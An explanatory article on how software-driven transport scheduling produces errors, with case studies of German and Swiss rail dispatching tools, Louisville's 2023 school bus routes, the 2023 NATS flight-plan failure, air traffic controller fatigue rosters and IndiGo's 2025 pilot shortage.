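# Scheduling Errors in Automated Transport and the Loss of Operator Skill

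## How transport is scheduled and what the software does

Transport scheduling means deciding which vehicle runs where, at what time and with which crew, and changing the plan when conditions change. Railways, airlines, bus companies and air traffic services once did this with paper and experience. Software now does much of it, and control room staff increasingly monitor and correct its output. They have to notice when the software is wrong and, if it stops, take over work they may not have done by hand for years.

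A scheduling error is a plan for vehicles, routes or crews that is wrong, unworkable or missing because of faulty data, rules, objectives or software. Its harm depends on the layer of planning where it occurs and on the people or systems between the plan and the moving vehicle.

### One train and one flight

Months before an intercity train runs from Zurich to Bern, timetable planners fix its departure, its stops and its path, which is the track it will occupy and when. They also leave slack, which is spare time or resources that keep one delay from causing the next. Slack uses up capacity, so busy lines have little of it. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, write that where trains on the network of Germany's rail infrastructure company fill a large share of the possible paths, the buffers between them are often minimal and delays spread from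 one train to the next.

The train then needs a trainset and a crew. The trainset has to end the day where its first service starts the next day, and reach a depot in time for maintenance. Crew planners have to respect working hours and rest periods, and each driver must know the route and the type of train. These problems interact, since a timetable that fits the track may need one more trainset than the railway owns. MOTIONAL (2026), a European research project, is developing algorithms that keep timetables and rolling stock plans consistent with each other. *50 years of OR in railway timetabling and rolling stock planning* (Correia Duarte et al., 2025) points out that in most European countries one organisation manages the track and others run the trains. The people planning paths and the people planning crews therefore often have different employers.

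When a door fault or a late connection disrupts the plan on the day, dispatchers and signallers adjust it. Dispatchers watch a corridor or a larger network and decide which train goes first, where one overtakes another and which track each uses. Signallers operate the signals and points in a small area and are directly responsible for safe movement there. The train company has its own dispatchers, and Deutsche Bahn's *AI in dispatching for a more modern railroad* (2024) presents separate tools for train-company and infrastructure dispatching. The driver then follows the signals.

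The protection system underlies all of this and prevents collisions regardless of the schedule. On a railway, its core is the interlocking, which lets a signal clear only if the points are correctly set, the track ahead is free and no conflicting route is set. Automatic braking guards against a driver missing a stop signal. If the timetable puts two trains on the same track at the same minute, the interlocking admits one and holds the other, which delays passengers. Buses have no equivalent system, so their drivers must watch for hazards themselves.

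For a flight from Lisbon to Zurich, the airline fixes its schedule months ahead and assigns an aircraft. Crew planners build pairings, which are runs of flights that begin and end at a crew's home base and stay within the legal limits on duty time. They then assign named pilots and cabin crew to them. Air traffic services also plan in layers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strategic planning (years to months ahead), pre-tactical planning (days to hours ahead) and tactical work during the flight.

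Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Each team handles one sector, a block of airspace, and tells pilots by radio when to climb, turn or slow down. Traffic managers instead adjust departure times and routes so that no airport or sector receives more aircraft than it can handle, which is called traffic flow management. If too many aircraft are forecast for a sector over France, a traffic manager may hold the Lisbon flight on the ground for twenty minutes or send it another way. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the main limit on airspace capacity is the controllers' ability to monitor the traffic.

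Supervisors in the control centre can add capacity by splitting a busy sector between two teams, if they have the staff. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) found that supervisors make this decision from information scattered over several platforms, without an integrated decision-support system.

Aviation also has a protection system, but a more limited one. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and, when two come dangerously close, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works independently of the schedule and the controller. A person does most of the work of keeping aircraft apart, and TCAS intervenes only when that fails, whereas railway equipment checks every movement before it begins.

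### How the software arrives at a plan

*Conflict-based search for real-time railway dispatching* (Luteberget, Ventura and Mannino, 2024) describes the dispatcher's problem as choosing a route and a schedule for each train, given the trains' current positions, so that no two use the same piece of track at once and the total delay is as small as possible.

The oldest method is a set of fixed rules, such as "the express goes first" or "the train that arrives first goes first". Zieger and Richta explain that most rule-based dispatching methods resolve conflicts between pairs of trains one at a time, in order of time or severity. This is fast, and anyone can follow the reasoning. But each solution is local, so letting an express through at one station may create a new conflict at the next, which the program must then resolve. It is also hard to tell how good the overall result is.

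An optimiser is software that searches for the plan with the lowest cost among those that satisfy stated constraints. A made-up example with two trains shows the parts. A regional train R and an express E both need the same single-track section. R arrives there at minute 0 and takes 6 minutes to clear it. E arrives at minute 2 and takes 3 minutes. Let $t_R$ and $t_E$ be the minutes at which they enter, and let $w$ be the weight of a minute's delay to the express compared with a minute's delay to the regional train. The objective is the weighted delay:

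$$\text{minimise}\quad w\,(t_E - 2) + t_R$$

One constraint is that no train can enter before it arrives:

$$t_R \ge 0, \qquad t_E \ge 2$$

The other is that the section holds one train at a time, so either the express waits for the regional train or the reverse:

$$t_E \ge t_R + 6 \quad\text{or}\quad t_R \ge t_E + 3$$

If the regional train goes first, the express enters at minute 6, four minutes late, and the weighted delay is $4w$. If the express goes first, the regional train waits until minute 5 and the weighted delay is 5. With equal weights, the regional train should go first, but if the weight of the express exceeds 1.25, the express should. Someone at the railway chose the weight, and the optimiser returns the plan with the lowest weighted delay for that choice.

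With two trains there are two possible orders. With ten there are 3,628,800, and a real problem adds alternative tracks, platforms and speeds.

ADA-PMB, the German tool that Zieger and Richta describe, is an optimiser of this kind in daily use. It minimises total delay at passenger and freight customers' stops, weighted by train priority, subject to constraints on running times, stops, train order and the technical conditions for safe operation. The program takes a snapshot of the traffic, builds the model and gives a commercial solver 60 seconds. It uses the resulting plan only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible one. The solver can prove this without finding the best plan, because it also calculates a minimum delay that no plan can go below. For example, if the plan has 100 minutes of weighted delay and the minimum is 92, the gap is at most 8%. To stay within the time limit,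 each installation covers a limited area and often looks only about 20 minutes ahead. Zieger and Richta counted six installations at the time of writing, handling between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day.

Optimisers are less common in control rooms than in the research literature. Luteberget and colleagues describe optimised train scheduling as missing from many traffic management systems, and Zieger and Richta acknowledge that publications on railway optimisation far outnumber successful installations.

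Machine-learned prediction finds patterns in past data, instead of working from a stated model, and uses them to estimate something unknown, such as how late a train will be in half an hour. ADA-PMB makes limited use of it. For trains whose previous solution is no longer usable, a model trained on earlier traffic situations predicts a likely speed profile, which the solver may use as a hint or discard. Zieger and Richta did not want machine learning to choose the plan itself, because it is hard to explain why such a model arrived at its answer, or to prove that the answer is the best one, and their company has a legal duty not to favour one train operator over another.

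In reinforcement learning, a program first acts more or less at random in a simulation, receives a numerical reward when trains reach their stops, and over many runs settles on behaviour that earns more. *The FLATLAND Framework* (Schneider, 2025) presents Flatland, an open-source simulator where researchers can experiment with the method on trains that move over a grid of track cells. The method is attractive because a trained model can produce a plan quickly. Deutsche Bahn's regional passenger company has tested it against a traffic simulation. It is still mostly research, and Mussi and colleagues list the difficulty of scaling it to large networks among its limitations.

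### The Swiss Rail Control System

Switzerland's crowded rail network carries more than 11,000 trains a day, according to Railway Gazette's *Frequentis to replace SBB communication system*. Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) developed its own traffic management system, the Rail Control System (RCS), and has used it since 2009. Four centres handle most dispatching, passenger information and technical operations. SBB lists them as Lausanne, Olten, Zurich Airport and Pollegio.

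The central module, RCS-Dispo, brings data from several systems into one display. Every two seconds it recalculates a forecast for the whole Swiss network, covering some 4,000 trains up to 90 minutes ahead. Each calculation takes no more than a second. These are the railway's own figures, from *The Swiss approach to traffic management optimisation* by Zischek, who ran SBB's modernisation programme.

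Suppose the Bern train leaves Zurich four minutes late. RCS-Dispo projects its course and compares it with every other train's, so the dispatcher can see conflicts in time to act. If two trains will need the same track at the same time, which is called an occupancy conflict, the software suggests a remedy. It also detects turnaround conflicts, where a trainset will arrive too late to form its next service, and connection conflicts, where passengers will miss the train they are changing to.

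Three further modules surround this core:

- RCS-HOT optimises the order of trains at bottlenecks such as the western approach to Zurich.
- RCS-ADL sends speed advice to drivers, so that a train can slow down gently instead of stopping at a red signal. In 2017 SBB was using it for more than 1,500 trains a day, its traffic management expert Daniel Achermann said in Global Railway Review's *The Swiss way to capacity optimisation for traffic management* (2017).
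- RCS-ALEA is a channel for reporting incidents.

The Belgian infrastructure company Infrabel adopted RCS too and completed its introduction in November 2016, for about 5,000 trains a day.

RCS forecasts and advises, while a different system, Iltis, controls the traffic. Its maker, Siemens Mobility, advertises fully automatic operation for trains that run to timetable. This includes automatic route setting, in which software requests each route from the interlocking as the train approaches. Iltis is more than 30 years old. SBB plans to invite bids for a successor from 2027 and finish installing it by the early 2040s, according to Railway Pro's *SBB is preparing a new generation of digital train control systems*. Railway News reports that Iltis sits above roughly 500 interlockings, some of which use relay technology from the 1950s. A mistake in an RCS forecast still has to pass the interlocking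 before any train moves.

### Which functions the machine performs

The word "automated" is a vague description of a control room unless we know which part of the work the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides that work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

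Degrees of automation are usually described on a ten-level scale, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applies to decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. Level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The council cautioned that the scale is qualitative, so the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. It also recommended lower levels for decisions with uncertain and risky consequences. Passing an aircraft from one controller to the next is predictable enough to automate, but instructing a pilot is less predictable because the pilot may be unable to comply or may misunderstand.

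ADA-PMB is a good test of the scheme. Its software gathers and analyses train positions without human help. It is at level 4 for the choice of action because it displays a recommendation, such as a changed order of trains, and the time left to act on it. The last function was still manual when Zieger and Richta wrote. The dispatcher read the recommendation in a separate window, looked up the trains in the main control system, judged whether the recommendation was sensible and then telephoned the signaller. Dispatchers under heavy stress, with many conflicts at once, did not use the recommendations. The company plans to replace the telephone call with a button that sends a plan the dispatcher has accepted straight to the signaller's screen, where the signaller can also accept or reject it.

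Mussi and colleagues describe the most automated form of train rescheduling that operators are exploring, in which the system detects a problem, decides what to do and acts. People review its performance and adjust settings such as the priority rules or the length of delay that triggers a response.

That is supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. An airline pilot does this for most of a flight with the autopilot engaged. The dispatcher with ADA-PMB does it only in part, and still has to know things that the software does not include. For example, its model leaves out conflicts in which two journeys depend on the same crew or trainset, partly because the data are not available. A recommendation can therefore satisfy every constraint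 in the model and still hold up a train whose driver the company needs elsewhere ten minutes later, a problem that only someone who knows the roster can see.

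## What a scheduling error is and how it arises

A recommendation that strands a driver in this way is a scheduling error, even though the optimiser worked as designed. The test is whether the plan that reaches the crews is wrong, unworkable or missing, and why. A wrong plan sends a bus past a school it should serve. An unworkable plan gives a driver 40 minutes for a run that nobody can finish in that time. A plan is missing when an aircraft is approaching a sector and the controller there has no route for it.

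A late train is the result of a scheduling error if the planners could have foreseen the trouble from information they had, or could have obtained, when they issued the plan. If the timetable allows six minutes for a stretch that takes eight on most days, the train will be late however well the driver drives, and the timetable is at fault. If a door jams and delays the train by four minutes, the timetable was sound and the delay is an ordinary one. Passengers usually cannot tell which kind of delay they are experiencing.

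A failure of the protection system is more dangerous than either. An interlocking that clears a signal onto an occupied track would endanger trains even under a perfect timetable. Sometimes temporary speed restrictions are lost from a signalling computer, as happened on a Welsh line in 2017. This is a borderline case between a scheduling error and a protection failure, because staff enter the restrictions as operating data and the protection system then relies on them.

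An operator's slip is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan, such as when a signaller means to send a train to platform 4 but selects platform 5. A slip can also cause a scheduling error, where the plan itself is faulty. If a planner types 40 minutes instead of the recorded 55, and the software builds a month of schedules on that number, the drivers receive a faulty plan.

### Where the fault can lie

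The most obvious cause of a scheduling error is wrong input data. An optimiser takes running times, pupil lists and the number of available drivers as given, so if a pupil list omits a school, the schedule will omit it too.

The harm from a missing constraint is harder to see, because a solver allows anything the model does not forbid. ADA-PMB can therefore recommend an order of trains that the train company cannot staff. A bus-routing program with no rule about crossing main roads may place a stop on the far side of one.

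A scheduling error can also come from a poorly chosen objective. If a railway sets its optimiser to minimise total delay, weighting every train equally, holding one train for 30 minutes adds less delay than holding ten trains for 4 minutes each, a total of 40 minutes. The program will hold the one train, every day if necessary, even if it is the last connection of the evening for everyone on board. The program is working as specified, so a better solver would find the same answer faster without correcting the error.

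With a software defect, the data, constraints and objective may all be right, and the program fails to do what its specification requires.

A plan that was correct when made can also become outdated. A dispatcher's 07:00 plan may be useless by 07:10 because a train has broken down. This is ordinary disruption if the dispatcher replaces the plan, but it becomes a scheduling error if the data feed or the software fails to update the plan and crews keep following the old instructions.

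### Three runs by one bus

This invented example shows how one wrong number in a schedule can cause delays throughout the day. A bus makes three runs in a row. The schedule allows 40 minutes for each, but a run takes either 40 or 55 minutes, with equal probability and independently of the others. The bus never leaves before its planned time.

Without slack, each slow run adds 15 minutes and nothing absorbs them. The average run is therefore 7.5 minutes late, and the last run ends late by an average of

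$$3 \times 7.5 = 22.5 \text{ minutes}$$

There are eight equally likely sequences of normal and slow runs. One has no slow run, three have one, three have two and one has three. The bus is at least 30 minutes late when two or three runs are slow, which happens half the time. It finishes on time in one sequence out of eight.

Now the planner inserts 10 minutes of slack after each of the first two runs. If $L_i$ is the lateness at the end of run $i$ and $D_i$ is the extra time that run takes (0 or 15), then

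$$L_1 = D_1, \qquad L_{i+1} = \max(0,\; L_i - 10) + D_{i+1}$$

The maximum is needed because a bus that arrives on time waits out its 10 minutes of slack and cannot save them for later. The first two runs have four possible outcomes.

| Runs 1 and 2 | Late at end of run 1 | Late at start of run 2 | Late at end of run 2 | Late at start of run 3 | Late at end of run 3, if normal | Late at end of run 3, if slow |
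|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal, normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| normal, slow | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| slow, normal | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| slow, slow | 15 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

The eight values in the last two columns add up to 90, so the average lateness is 90/8 = 11.25 minutes. The worst case is 25 minutes, down from 45.

The planned work now takes 140 minutes of bus and driver time instead of 120, and the last run actually ends later, on average 151.25 minutes after the start instead of 142.5. In return, passengers get a more reliable timetable. Airlines face the same choice when scheduling crews, as IndiGo's passengers in India found when its rosters broke down in December 2025.

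Planning 40 minutes for a run that takes 47.5 minutes on average is a scheduling error, whereas a run that takes 55 minutes on a particular Tuesday is an ordinary delay. The error comes from wrong input data. An optimiser makes it worse if its objective is to minimise bus time and its data give 40 minutes for every run, because it will remove the slack, which would serve no purpose if those data were correct.

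### Louisville, August 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville, Kentucky, started its school year on 9 August 2023 with new bus routes. Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. The school board hired the consultants Prismatic Services to find out why, and their report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, came out in March 2024.

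AlphaRoute produced the routes using optimisation software. Under its contract, the company would optimise for the objectives the district chose, within the district's constraints. The district wanted fewer routes because it was short of drivers. It had already cut about 200 routes over six or seven years but still ran 770 in 2021–22. In early July 2023, AlphaRoute reported a solution with 567 buses.

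Two other changes took effect on the same day. New school start times, mostly 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, let one bus serve several schools in turn. A new school choice plan let families in West Louisville choose a school near home. Pupils already enrolled could stay where they were, so the buses had to serve two sets of boundaries at once. District staff estimated that the choice plan alone would have required about 100 more routes. The plan's designers did not have to check whether the transport department could run it.

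AlphaRoute collected the district's requirements in a spreadsheet, and several answers were guesses. The district wrote "60?" for the number of seconds to allow per stop and "10?" for each pupil boarding. AlphaRoute noted 30 and 5 beside these answers. The margin for arriving before the morning bell shrank from 15–20 minutes to 5. Prismatic Services judged that such changes made a plan with few buses easier to find but probably harder to drive. For a hypothetical run with ten stops and 40 pupils, the district's figures allow 1,000 seconds at stops and AlphaRoute's allow 500. If the district's guesses were accurate, the schedule would be more than eight minutes too short for that run, even without traffic, and 25 minutes too short for three such runs.

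The objective also changed. The district had asked for efficiency that would improve pupils' experience, with less crowded buses, shorter rides and later starts for older pupils. AlphaRoute's working version began with reducing the number of buses and left out crowding and ride length. AlphaRoute's notes capped rides at 70 minutes for most pupils and 90 for those at magnet schools, which draw from the whole district. A cap does not make a solver shorten rides that are already under it.

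Before 2023, most drivers made two runs each morning and two each afternoon. By January 2024, 324 of the 564 afternoon buses had four or five runs. The lateness on the first day looks much like the three-run example. Of the morning arrivals that the buses' GPS recorded, 68% were late. The share was 45% at schools with a 7:40 start, 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40. Some arrivals are missing from the GPS data, and some buses may have registered at a nearby depot instead of the school, but neither problem obviously explains why lateness rose from one start time to the next.

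Besides being timed too tightly, the routes as delivered left out two schools and gave no stops to about 1,500 pupils who had kept their old schools. Some did not account for equipment that pupils with disabilities are legally entitled to. Others required children to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk, and a few sent buses into Indiana and back. These are all scheduling errors, but their causes are less certain. An omitted school might come from a gap in the district's files or a fault in how AlphaRoute processed them, and a detour through Indiana could come from bad map data as easily as from bad code.

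The driver shortage explains why the district accepted a plan with so little slack, but it cannot explain a missing school. Because schools open an hour apart, a bus has about three hours for all its morning runs and will be late if they take longer. Six extra start times around the main ones were supposed to help, but Prismatic Services found that they led only 17 buses to serve four or more start times in a morning.

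Poor preparation allowed the plan to go into use. The transport department took almost no part in the planning, and its coordinators first saw the finished routes in mid-July, when they would normally be making final adjustments. They then worked 35 days in a row to fix the routes. Several days before term, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. Prismatic Services' *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2024), a summary for state legislators, reports little evidence of active project management.

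AlphaRoute, however, says that someone added 5,000 stops to the system after the company delivered its solution, without updating travel times or adjusting later trips. That would make buses late, and it would be the district's error, but it would not explain the schools and pupils missing on delivery. The company also says it delivered a final product in May and that the district asked for a new solution with new data in June. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), the auditor replied that emails and interviews showed the May files were incomplete and meant only for checking stop locations. WHAS11 reported that the district's superintendent accepted most of the audit but called some of its conclusions inaccurate.

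Buses continued to run late after the confusion of the first day. In January 2024, auditors watched morning arrivals at 12 schools, and at 10 of them at least one bus came after the bell. The district had by then had five months to fix the omissions and teach drivers their routes, which suggests that the plan's timing was itself a large part of the problem.

### One flight plan, 28 August 2023

Nineteen days after Louisville's first day of school, a scheduling error with a different cause disrupted air travel across the United Kingdom. The program at fault used fixed rules, with no optimiser or machine learning, to translate flight plans for NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK.

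An airline's flight plan lists the waypoints, or named positions, along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, passes the plan to the countries on the way. At NATS a message switch hands it to a processor called FPRSA-R, which works out the part of the route that lies in UK airspace and sends it on to the system that supplies the controllers' workstations. At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, the processor received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives the sequence that followed:

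1. Eurocontrol had converted the plan to a European format and added many waypoints. The message therefore contained both the route as the airline had filed it and a longer version.
2. FPRSA-R searched for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and found the waypoint APSOV.
3. It then searched for the exit point, which also had to appear in the filed plan. The first candidate was SITET, one of Eurocontrol's additions, so the program rejected it.
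4. The next candidate, ETRAT, was not in the filed plan either, and the program rejected that too.
5. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The letters DVL did appear in the filed plan, so the program accepted it. But in the filed plan they stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
6. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The program raised a critical error, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode, so that no corrupt data would reach the controllers.
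7. The backup processor took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and stopped in the same way.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and room, and would have kept working through a hardware failure, but it ran the same code, so it couldn't protect against an error in that code.

Restarting did not help either. The message switch removed a plan from its queue only when the processor confirmed that it had handled the plan, and a processor in maintenance mode could not send that confirmation. Each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the Paris flight's plan again and the processor stopped again. The engineers had created a separate queue to hold back new messages, but did not know that the Paris plan was in the switch's queue. The processor's log recorded an error but not which flight plan had caused it.

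The specialist engineer was on call at home, as was normal on a public holiday, and reached the site at 11:47. NATS called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39. Within about 20 minutes, the manufacturer's staff, who knew how the switch and the processor interacted, told the operator how to isolate the message. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

Until then, staff typed in flight data by hand. They could manage about 60 plans an hour, while the processor handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. The controllers' system held data for the next four hours of traffic, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or level, so much of the typing went into correcting outdated plans. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others,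 some for days, and cost airlines about £65 million. It caused no reported safety incident.

The cause is better established here than in Louisville. NATS's design document covered duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer acknowledged that it missed the necessary logic when writing the code. That logic would have made the program ignore a matching name that came before the flight's entry into UK airspace.

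NATS stressed how unlikely the event was. Its investigation lists six conditions that had to coincide, including that the two waypoints lay on either side of UK airspace and that the filed plan did not contain the true exit point. The processor had handled over 15 million plans since 2018 without this happening. Testers could not try every combination, so they had fed it large volumes of historic and simulated plans and checked the output.

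That defence weakened in July 2024, when the Civil Aviation Authority's panel added new evidence to its review. The 2018 version of the software lacked the same logic, but it had a separate test that would have caught the nonsensical result and passed the flight to staff for manual handling while the processor continued with the rest. NATS did not know the test existed. The manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the new version did not include the test. The 15 million flights are a poor measure of the risk because, in the first years of that period, the software could have received such a plan without stopping.

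NATS argued that stopping was the safest response because the program could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, and could not pass the plan to a person because it had not finished its checks. The panel thought the system should have set the plan aside and kept going. The 2018 version shows that this was technically possible. Cyprus Mail reported that NATS's flight data system failed again in September 2026 because of a software defect, which NATS's chief executive described as unrelated.

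### A plan that meets every constraint

A program can return a plan that meets all the district's stated requirements, with every bus within its capacity, every ride under the maximum and every pupil at school before the bell, but that the drivers cannot carry out. This is an error under the definition used here, which includes faults in the stated constraints. If the plan is unworkable because a rule is missing or a figure is wrong, the error is in the description of the problem that people gave the solver.

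Louisville nearly fits this case, but its plan broke some of its own constraints. The district allowed buses to drop pupils up to 40 minutes before the bell, yet one bus had to serve three schools that all opened at 7:40, and an auditor saw it leaving the first at 6:50. Principals also found runs scheduled to drop pupils more than 40 minutes before the bell. The invented bus without slack fits the case better. On paper, each run follows the previous one with no gap, but in practice the whole sequence runs on time one day in eight.

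A failure is a scheduling error only if the planners could have corrected a particular figure, rule, objective or piece of code with the information available at the time, and if the correction would have changed the plan. Without this limit, every failure would count, because someone can always name a constraint afterwards that would have prevented it. The unrealistic boarding time in Louisville and the missing logic in NATS's flight-plan processor meet this test, but a driver falling ill at the wheel does not.

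Sometimes no workable plan exists. If a district has promised transport to 60,000 pupils and has drivers for 40,000, an optimiser should return the result that the problem has no solution. The error begins if someone then shortens the boarding times or lengthens the permitted rides until a plan appears. James Craig, a member of Louisville's school board, said that the district did not have the people to transport every pupil who wanted a ride, according to WHAS11.

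It is uncertain whether that was already true in August 2023. Prismatic Services calculated that 500 buses making three runs each had enough seats for about 65,000 pupils, but counting seats ignores distance and traffic. Its comparison with Anne Arundel County in Maryland is more persuasive. That district covers a larger area and had about 64,000 eligible pupils, against Louisville's 63,000, yet managed with 519 buses and three start times. Anne Arundel had counted how many pupils actually rode the bus before it changed its schedule, whereas Louisville had given AlphaRoute a list of all eligible pupils.

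## How a faulty schedule endangers people

Interlockings and air traffic controllers keep trains and aircraft apart even when the schedule is wrong, so most scheduling errors cause only delays. But these defences don't cover every hazard. An interlocking can detect a train on the track ahead, but not that the driver has slept only three hours. Automatic braking enforces only the speed limits stored in its memory. When a schedule collapses, it can also endanger people by overloading staff, leaving passengers in the wrong place or leading a driver to try to make up time.

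### How rosters approach the legal limits

A crew-planning program treats the law on working hours as a set of constraints. Suppose an airline has 30 flights a day, each taking two hours of duty, and a crew may work 10 hours. (The figures are made up.) If the limit is $L$ hours, the smallest number of crews is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{30}{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor} \right\rceil$$

where the inner brackets round down to whole flights and the outer ones round up to whole crews. At 10 hours, each crew covers five flights and six crews are enough. If every crew stopped at eight hours, the airline would need eight.

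An optimiser set to minimise the number of crews will return the plan with six crews, each working exactly 10 hours, because its objective gives no value to a shorter day. This plan has no slack, so if a crew's third flight runs an hour late, the crew cannot legally finish its fifth. If the government lowers the limit to eight hours, the same six crews can cover only 24 of the 30 flights.

A roster may be legal and still unsafe, because hours on duty are a crude measure of tiredness. Airline scheduling tools typically include a biomathematical fatigue model, according to *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations* (2024), by the Scientific Expert Panel on Air Traffic Controller Safety, Work Hours, and Health. The model estimates how tired a person will be at each point in a roster from time awake, prior sleep and time of day.

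In a simplified version, sleep pressure $S$ lies between 0 and 1. It rises while a person is awake and falls more quickly during sleep. If $S_0$ is its value at the start of a period and $t$ is the number of hours since then,

$$S_{\text{awake}} = 1-(1-S_0)\,e^{-t/18}, \qquad S_{\text{asleep}} = S_0\,e^{-t/4}$$

The body clock adds an alerting effect $C$, which here peaks at 17:00 and is lowest at 05:00. At hour $h$ of the day,

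$$C = 0.2\cos\frac{2\pi(h-17)}{24}$$

The fatigue score is $S - C$, and the constants are only illustrative. In this example, two people each go to bed with a sleep pressure of 0.6. One sleeps eight hours and gets up at 07:00, and the other sleeps three and a quarter hours before a night shift and gets up at 21:00.

| | S on waking | Time after 8 hours awake | S at that time | C at that time | Fatigue score |
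|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day worker | 0.08 | 15:00 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Night worker | 0.27 | 05:00 | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.73 |

Both have been awake for eight hours, so a rule that counted only hours would treat them alike. In this example, most of the difference comes from the time of day.

The fatigue model's weak point is its input. A roster lists duty times but not sleep, so the model has to predict when people will sleep, and a pilot with a new baby or a long commute will sleep less than predicted. Delays also change the duty times. If planners set a maximum fatigue score, a cost-minimising optimiser will also tend to build rosters that come close to it.

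### US air traffic controllers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked three sleep scientists, Mark Rosekind, Erin Flynn-Evans and Charles Czeisler, to assess the risk of fatigue among its controllers. They had ten weeks, and analysed the recorded hours of more than 10,000 controllers. Supervisors had drawn up the rosters by hand, without an optimiser. In March 2024, supervisors at the agency's 313 facilities still worked this way, although the FAA had bought a scheduling tool for $17 million in 2010.

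Their main concern was a pattern called the 2-2-1, or "rattler". A controller works two afternoon shifts, then two morning shifts, then a midnight shift that begins the same day the second morning shift ends. The five shifts fit into four days and are followed by 80 hours off. Each shift starts earlier than the last, and twice a week the controller has only eight or nine hours between shifts to travel, eat and sleep.

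A 2012 NASA study found that controllers slept an average of 3.25 hours in the break before the midnight shift. In sleep logs from Miami in 1995, the figure was 2.4 hours. Yet in the first ten weeks of 2024, 99.6% of the midnight shifts that followed a day shift on the same date met the rest rule's intended minimum of eight hours off.

Some schedules were more extreme, though the panel called them allowable under current policy. One controller worked all 70 days of the period, 69 of them on night shifts. Another worked every day in January, starting about 3.4 hours earlier each day, which amounts to living on a 20.6-hour day.

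The panel also found apparent breaches of the rules, including 562 morning shifts that began less than nine hours after the previous shift. It wanted these records verified in a larger dataset. According to CNN (2024), Rosekind, the panel's chairman, told reporters that planned and worked hours often differ. A fatigue check on the published roster alone would miss these differences.

There is good evidence that the pattern cuts sleep and that lost sleep impairs performance. The evidence linking the pattern to accidents is weaker. In the NASA study, 18% of controllers reported an operational event in the past year, and 56% of those named fatigue as a contributor, but these are the controllers' own judgements. The panel knew of no error, incident or accident tied to the breaches it found. It did cite several investigations that had raised concerns about controllers' schedules, including investigations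 of runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle wrongly on a runway) in Chicago and Los Angeles.

The drive home may be the more immediate danger. In a survey of more than 4,000 controllers, published in 2001, 36% said they had fallen asleep at the wheel while commuting for a midnight shift.

Some of the FAA's own research, however, found that performance on the 2-2-1 was no worse than on other patterns, or even better. The panel objected that these studies compared it with schedules that also cause fatigue, such as five night shifts in a row in a 1973 study. The objection is fair, and it means the studies cannot show that the 2-2-1 is safe, but it doesn't show how many errors a better pattern would prevent.

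In response, the FAA (2024) ordered at least 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, to take effect within 90 days. The FAA and the controllers' union later agreed to require 12 hours off after a midnight shift and to limit consecutive overtime. With 12 hours off required before a midnight shift, a controller who finishes a morning shift at 14:00 cannot start a midnight shift until 02:00, which rules out the usual form of the 2-2-1.

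### IndiGo, December 2025

India tightened its rules on pilots' duty in 2025 to reduce fatigue, and the country's largest airline could not crew its timetable under them. Hindustan Times' *IndiGo to follow revised pilot duty norms* (2026) lists the main changes:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rest | 36 hours | 48 hours, including two full nights at home base |
| Hours that count as night | midnight to 05:00 | midnight to 06:00 |
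| Consecutive night duties | no limit | two |
| Night landings per week | six | two |
| Flying time | 125 hours a month | 100 hours in 28 days |

An airline whose pilots all flew up to the old monthly limit would need about 15% more pilots to fly the same hours, after adjusting for the shorter 28-day period. The limits on night work can be more restrictive, because an airline may have enough pilots in total but none who may legally fly on a given night.

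The new rules applied from 1 November. Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers at airports, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). The DGCA, India's civil aviation regulator, appointed a four-member committee to investigate.

The committee blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules and weak management control. Over-optimisation here meant management's drive to get the most use out of crews, aircraft and the network, which had left little margin in the rosters. Business Today's *DGCA exemption for IndiGo on ‘pilot rest periods’ ends today* explains that the airline had built its rosters to maximise duty periods. The airline relied increasingly on swapping aircraft between flights and on deadheading (flying crews as passengers to where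 they are needed). The reserve of pilots beyond the minimum for the schedule was zero in December and 3% by February.

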